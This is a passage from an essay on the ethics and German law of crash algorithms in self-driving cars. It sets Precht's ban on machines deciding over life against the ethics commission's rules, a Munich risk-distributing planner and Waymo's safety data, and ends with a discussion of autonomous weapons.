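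The rule is plausible for the children, but the result depends on when one asks who is in danger. Hilgendorf counts people as equally endangered even if the threat to them is not yet acute. He applies this to the captain of a crashing airliner, who must steer toward an almost empty region rather than a city if he can still choose. The situation of a car with two seconds left and several paths open is in some ways like the captain's, and the man at the roadside then seems less clearly safe.

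The two lawyers therefore agree about the bystander, but for different reasons. Joerden treats driving straight on as an omission, the failure to swerve. Hilgendorf replies that most traffic injuries would then result from omissions. A marksman who hits his target has acted, even though he could have aimed to one side. Hilgendorf's argument is stronger on this point, since a car that runs someone over at speed actively causes the injury.

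Reinhard Merkel, a criminal lawyer and member of the German Ethics Council, a separate advisory body, defended a bolder position that same month, as transcribed in Deutscher Ethikrat's *Autonome Systeme. Wie intelligente Maschinen uns verändern* (2017). Merkel asks his students about a switchman who can save ten workers by diverting an engine onto a track where a man is sleeping with his legs across the rail. More than 90 percent want him to divert the engine. When Merkel asks them to imagine that the legs are their own, about 20 percent still do. He concludes that the sleeper has no duty to give up his legs, so the switchman may not take them.

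Merkel nevertheless thinks that programmers may program a car to make a choice that no human may make on the spot. At the time of programming, the accident is a remote possibility and nobody knows who its victims would be. Lawyers call this a permitted risk, one that people may create because the activity is useful and they take due care. Merkel says that before every summer weekend we know roughly how many people will die on the motorways and still allow the traffic, but that we would have to ban it if we knew the name of one of them. He therefore found the commission too hesitant. In his view, the legislator must decide, and if it permits programs that minimise harm, it must require the car to run over one person rather than four.

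Joerden's comparison with a bomb leaves out the fact that a safer car benefits most of the people it endangers, whereas a bomb benefits nobody who walks past it. Anonymity is therefore not the only point in Merkel's favour. But his comparison with weekend traffic leaves out the fact that a swerving car would be steered towards one person in order to save four others. Hilgendorf also relies on permitted risk, but only to protect the manufacturer. Carmakers may install collision-avoidance systems for the same reason that they may install airbags, even though airbags occasionally kill someone. The death is still a wrong, and the person in the car's path may defend himself against it.

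### The brake failure under these rules

In the brake-failure example, Joerden's reasoning rules out swerving onto the pavement, but he leaves open whether a car must ever kill its own passenger to save others. Hilgendorf would also keep the car off the pavement. He discusses a concrete pillar instead of the wall and finds no duty to steer into it, even if more people would survive. Both arguments suggest that the five would die. Merkel's argument would spare them but leave open whether the pedestrian or the passenger dies instead.

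The commission's rules give no clear answer. The pedestrian is uninvolved, so the car may not sacrifice him. The BMVI report also says that nobody may impose a duty to die for others on a car's user, which counts against steering into the wall. If the five on the road are uninvolved too, driving on seems to sacrifice them for the passenger. The report does not define who is involved, or say whether a car that stays on course is sacrificing anyone. This lack of an answer fits rule 8, which states that such cases resist clear standards.

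Only the empty car is an easy case, since rule 7 requires it to hit the wall.

### What became law

The government responded within weeks with an action plan, Bundesregierung (2017). It interpreted rule 9 narrowly, saying that a program to reduce injuries could be defensible only if it respected the bans on offsetting victims and on sacrificing the uninvolved. The government also promised a legal framework that would make the principles for unavoidable accidents binding, but it listed only three and left out the ban on offsetting. The three were that cars should avoid such situations as far as possible, that injury to people is always worse than damage to property, and that nobody may classify people by personal features.

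Parliament passed the act on autonomous driving in 2021, and it came into force on 28 July of that year. It added rules to the Road Traffic Act for vehicles that drive without a human driver in approved operating areas, while a person known as the technical supervisor can switch them off from outside. Under section 1e, each of these vehicles must have an accident-avoidance system, and the act sets three requirements for it:

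- Its designers must aim at avoiding and reducing damage.
- If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, the system must take their importance into account, with human life as the highest priority.
- If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, the system may not weigh them further by personal features.

These requirements make rule 7 and the first part of rule 9 legally binding. They do not mention the offsetting of victims, the number of people injured or the protection of the uninvolved. The act does not say that a car may steer at a bystander, and an ordinary statute cannot override Article 1 of the Basic Law, even if "reducing damage" could be read as an instruction to kill one person instead of five. Merkel had wanted the legislature to decide that question. A manufacturer whose car could save five people by driving onto the pavement must still look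 for the answer in the constitution and the criminal code, which Merkel, Joerden and Hilgendorf interpret differently.

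## May a car's program decide over human life?

Precht's second claim is that no machine may decide over human life. This claim would hold even if a program could settle moral questions as well as any human.

Precht's position on self-driving cars is poorly documented. According to the publisher's summary, his 2020 essay demands a ban for computers and robots in general, and he does not discuss driverless cars in the opening chapters. The announcement of one of his lectures, DAI Heidelberg's *Richard David Precht*, mentions them and raises the question of who is responsible for AI's decisions, but the wording is the organiser's. Precht has no documented answer on what a car should do in a dilemma, whether he opposes automated driving itself, or what he thinks of the ethics commission. Any answer has to be inferred from his general demand.

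Applied to cars, the demand rests on the contrast between a driver, who reacts in the moment, and a program written long before the accident. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) points out in *Tod durch Algorithmus?* that crash algorithms make it possible for the first time to regulate the course of such an accident in advance. Precht argues that a program that does so passes judgement on people, and that a society that lets machines do this becomes less humane. He concludes that society should forbid such programs. In the essay he also cites the philosopher Günther Anders's warning, quoted by Kirschfeld, that people believe they may, and even must, do whatever they can do.

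A car probably does not judge anybody. A judge considers what a defendant has done and deserves, whereas a car that brakes for an obstacle assesses no one. The word "judge" fits better if the program compares two pedestrians and picks the one whose death counts for less.

The claim about a less humane society is stronger. In ti&m's interview *Digital ethics*, the machine ethicist Oliver Bendel says that we cannot and should not forgive machines as we forgive people. He says Precht took up this idea at a summit in Düsseldorf in autumn 2023. A bereaved family can listen to a driver, accuse him and perhaps forgive him. After a crash caused by software, they face a manufacturer, an operator and possibly hundreds of developers, none of whom was there. But every driverless car takes away the chance to confront and perhaps forgive a driver, even if its engineers never considered ethics, so this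 loss is as much an argument against driverless cars as against ethical programming.

### Where Precht and the commission part ways

Precht and the commission largely agree about dilemma situations. His ban would cover the choices between lives that, according to rule 8, cannot be programmed in a way that is beyond ethical doubt. It would also cover ranking people by personal features, which rule 9 forbids.

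They disagree about the rest of rule 9, which says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be defensible. A ban on *all* ethical programming would rule that out. Taken literally, it would also forbid software that puts people before property and animals, as rule 7 and the act of 2021 require. Nobody could then program an empty car with failed brakes to hit a wall instead of five pedestrians. Precht can hardly want this, so it is fairer to read him as objecting to programs that weigh people against people.

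Bendel holds roughly that position, although he has built "moral machines" for years. In 2012 he helped develop a formula that would let a car count and assess potential victims, but he advised against using it. He would still let cars brake or swerve for hedgehogs and tortoises, as long as this endangers no road user. He told ti&m that the commission reached the same conclusion as he did. He is right about ranking people, but he overlooks that rule 9 leaves room for reducing injuries. The computer scientists Werner Damm and Martin Fränzle take the opposite view in the University of Oldenburg's *When machines decide*, insisting that autonomous systems must be programmed on the basis of ethical standards.

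In *Todesalgorithmus*, the media scholar Roberto Simanowski (2020) argues that somebody must decide beforehand whether the car avoids the child or the pensioners, and that any decision breaks the ban on offsetting lives. Yet he also thinks it would be morally irresponsible not to introduce self-driving cars, because they will cause fewer accidents. If he is right, morality requires self-driving cars, while the constitution forbids every possible program for them. But he assumes that every program chooses between the child and the pensioners, and one that simply brakes might not.

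### Braking is also a decision

Suppose a manufacturer follows Precht and programs its cars to brake as hard as they can and stay in their lane. In the brake-failure example, the five people on the road die. The engineers would have chosen this rule knowing that it would sometimes kill more people than necessary. If it is wrong to settle in advance who will die, the braking rule seems wrong too.

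Precht could answer that the braking rule does not refer to people, so the car responds in the same way to a child, a pensioner and a fallen crate. But a rule that spares the young works only if somebody has first assigned different values to people. A town council that sets a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour instead of 30 also knows that more pedestrians will die, but nobody would say that it had passed judgement on them.

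This is a good answer, but it only justifies a ban on ranking people, not on counting them. The rule "minimise deaths" ignores age, sex and status just as "always brake" does, since it counts each person as one. If ignoring these differences is enough to make a rule acceptable, the car may also swerve onto the pavement and kill one pedestrian instead of five. To rule this out, Precht has to appeal to human dignity, as he did in the *t3n* interview, and he then faces the dispute among Joerden, Hilgendorf and Merkel about what dignity requires.

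A rule that ignores who people are still endangers some more than others. A car that always stays in its lane endangers people crossing the road but protects people on the pavement. It also protects its own occupants, who usually survive a collision with a pedestrian, and a manufacturer may like the rule for that reason.

### Half a metre for the cyclist

Most of the harm that a car's software could cause or prevent arises outside dilemma situations. For example, when a driverless car overtakes a cyclist on a country road, keeping further to the left makes the cyclist safer but brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. The following invented figures give the risk of serious injury per million overtakings.

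| Gap to the cyclist | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Total risk | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Half a metre wider | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| A full metre wider | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.7 |

Nobody on this road is facing death, and each risk is tiny, but a large fleet might overtake cyclists 100 million times. With the normal gap, 400 cyclists and 100 passengers would be seriously injured. With half a metre more, 100 cyclists and 200 passengers would be. Engineers who chose the wider gap would spare 300 cyclists, but 100 more passengers would be injured, even though no car had selected a victim.

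Engineers cannot avoid the choice, because the car has to pass the bicycle at some distance or stay behind it, and waiting also carries risks. An engineer who considers only which gap feels comfortable to the passenger still distributes the risk. The most serious difficulty for Precht's ban is that the software will distribute risk even if engineers are forbidden to consider whether the distribution is fair.

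Knollmann (2019), in *Ethik & autonomes Fahren IV*, explains why real driving is more like the cyclist example than the trolley problem. The trolley problem is one decision with known consequences, while a car makes a continuous series of decisions with incomplete information, since its sensors have a limited range and a parked van can hide a child. Engineers can model this as a partially observable Markov decision process. The program assigns probabilities to the possible states of its surroundings, looks for the sequence of actions with the greatest expected benefit, and recalculates as new data come in. The designers decide what counts as a benefit, such as arriving quickly or not touching the crash barrier.

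Knollmann asks how a designer should compare a 30 percent chance of a severe injury with a 70 percent chance of a slight one. The answer depends on how much worse the severe injury is. If a slight injury counts as 1 and a severe one as 2, the expected harm is 0.6 for the first risk and 0.7 for the second, so the car should accept the risk of the severe injury. If a severe injury counts as 10, the figures are 3 and 0.7, and the car should accept the risk of the slight one. The two risks are equal when a severe injury counts as about 2.3. A person has to decide how much a severe injury counts, because sensors cannot measure it.

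### The Munich planner

Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich made such choices explicit in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. The paper builds on an earlier one co-written by the philosopher Christoph Lütge, who had been a member of the ethics commission.

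Their program generates many possible paths for the next few seconds. For each one, it predicts where the other road users will probably be and calculates the probability of colliding with each of them. It then estimates how badly each person would be hurt, using a model based on accident data and factors such as speed, mass and whether the person is protected by a vehicle. It multiplies the probability of a collision by the estimated harm to get the risk to that person.

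The planner chooses a path according to five principles. It tries to keep the total risk low, give priority to whoever would be worst off and avoid large differences in risk between people. It also considers who is responsible for the danger and sets a limit on the risk that the car should impose on anyone. It combines these principles with ordinary aims such as comfort and progress towards the destination.

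The cyclist example shows how the principles can conflict. A full metre gives the lowest total risk. Half a metre is better for equality and for the person who is worst off, whose risk is 2 in a million instead of 2.2. A simplified version could add up the total risk, the difference between the two individual risks and the higher of the two. Half a metre then scores 6 and a full metre 6.6, and the car chooses the lower score. If the total risk counts five times as much as each of the other two, the scores are 18 and 17.4, and the car moves out to a full metre. A maximum of 2 in a million per person would rule out everything except half a metre.

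The researchers ran the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and released the code. Simulation can show whether the software follows its principles, but not whether the weights are just. People can at least read the weights and argue about them, which they cannot do if the same priorities are hidden in a comfort setting.

The planner does not consider anyone's age or sex, but estimates of harm can still depend on personal features. The philosopher Patrick Lin described the problem in 2014 with two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A car that must hit one of them and is programmed to minimise injury should aim at the one with the helmet, who is thus punished for being careful. A system that estimated how frail people are could protect the frail by giving them more room when overtaking. In an unavoidable collision, the same estimate would direct the car at the healthy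 person, although rule 9 forbids distinctions by physical constitution.

Precht could accept the planner in ordinary traffic and still keep his ban for dilemma situations. The planner has no built-in boundary between the two, because it makes the same calculation whether the probability of a collision is one in a million or nearly one. But engineers could program the car to stop comparing people and brake in its lane if every available path put somebody above a fixed level of risk. That would be a workable version of Precht's demand, though people would sometimes die whom the planner could have saved.

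### Rare dilemmas and the cost of waiting

Knollmann also doubts that dilemma situations deserve so much attention, since they are already very rare and should become rarer as traffic becomes safer. A collision in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 is probably more typical. A driverless car from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, hit a child who had run into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a primary school. The child suffered minor injuries. According to Waymo, the car had braked from about 27 to under 10 kilometres per hour. The main issue was how fast the car had been driving past the school, since the software did not have to choose between victims.

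Rarity does not refute Precht's objection, though. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the law on hijacked aircraft although nobody had ever used it to shoot down a plane. A rule that ranked old people below young ones would likewise be an insult to the old even if no car ever applied it. But rarity matters if the dispute keeps safer cars off the road.

The evidence that self-driving cars are safer comes mainly from Waymo. In a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, compared the company's cars with human drivers on similar streets in the same areas. The cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. They had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 92 percent fewer with injured pedestrians and 82 percent fewer with injured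 cyclists. The company later extended the count to 96 million miles, up to June 2025, and reported 91 percent fewer serious crashes.

These differences are too large to dismiss because of who published them, but the comparison has limits. It leaves out motorways, and estimates of human crash rates are uncertain because drivers do not report every minor crash to the police. Fatal crashes are so rare that even 96 million miles are too few to measure their rate reliably, since American traffic causes only slightly more than one death per 100 million miles. The figures also cover only one company's cars in a few mostly sunny cities, so they do not show that other companies' cars are equally safe. Competition is growing, and Herger (2026), in *Why We're Developing Self-Driving Cars—and Often Forget the Reasons*, puts the number of US metropolitan areas with at least two robotaxi fleets at 15 by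 October 2026.

Germany is behind, although it has had a law for driverless vehicles since 2021. In 2025, Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA was testing self-driving minibuses in Hamburg with safety drivers on board. Herger lists Europe among the regions where companies are still preparing commercial services. In Auto Bild's interview *Autonomes Fahren*, the mobility researcher Andreas Herrmann of the University of St. Gallen considered Germany almost left behind on robotaxis.

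About 2,800 people a year die on German roads. If driverless cars took over a tenth of the traffic and halved the deaths in that tenth, a year's delay would mean about 140 more deaths. Both assumptions are illustrative, but any deaths caused by delay matter as much as those caused by an accident algorithm.

Precht's ban need not cause such a delay. A car that brakes in its lane needs no ranking of victims, so manufacturers can sell it before philosophers agree on one. If the ban also covered how cars distribute risk in ordinary traffic, engineers would have to give up a means of protecting cyclists and pedestrians. Demanding a perfect solution to every dilemma before allowing the cars on the road could cause just as many deaths, and supporters of ethical programming are more likely than Precht to make that demand.

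### From cars to weapons

In 2026, Precht's public statements about machines and killing concern weapons. According to Express' *Enormes Gefahrenpotenzial* (2026), he said in a July podcast that he was watching the enthusiasm for AI weapons "with extreme horror". He wants states to outlaw these weapons like nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but expects nothing to happen until there has been an accident.

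Precht is not worried that machines will turn against humanity of their own accord. In the podcast he denied having "Terminator fantasies". When Sichrovsky (2026) asked him that November, in *Richard David Precht über KI*, whether AI would physically kill us, he called malicious AI a "ghost debate". This fits his 2020 position, which was aimed at people who hand decisions over to machines.

Governments have moved slowly to regulate autonomous weapons. Fersen (2026) reports in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen* that the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a text about lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva in September. The text is not binding, and the United States and Russia pressed for softer wording until the last night of the talks.

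Precht's second claim is more convincing for weapons than for cars. A car injures people when something has gone wrong, and its engineers can leave any comparison between people out of its program. An autonomous weapon that attacks people has to select whom to kill, because that is its purpose. Yet banning ethical programming would be the wrong remedy for weapons. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor" that would stop a weapon from firing when an attack would violate the laws of war. A literal ban would prohibit this restraint but still allow the weapon. Outlawing the weapon itself, as Precht now demands, avoids this problem.
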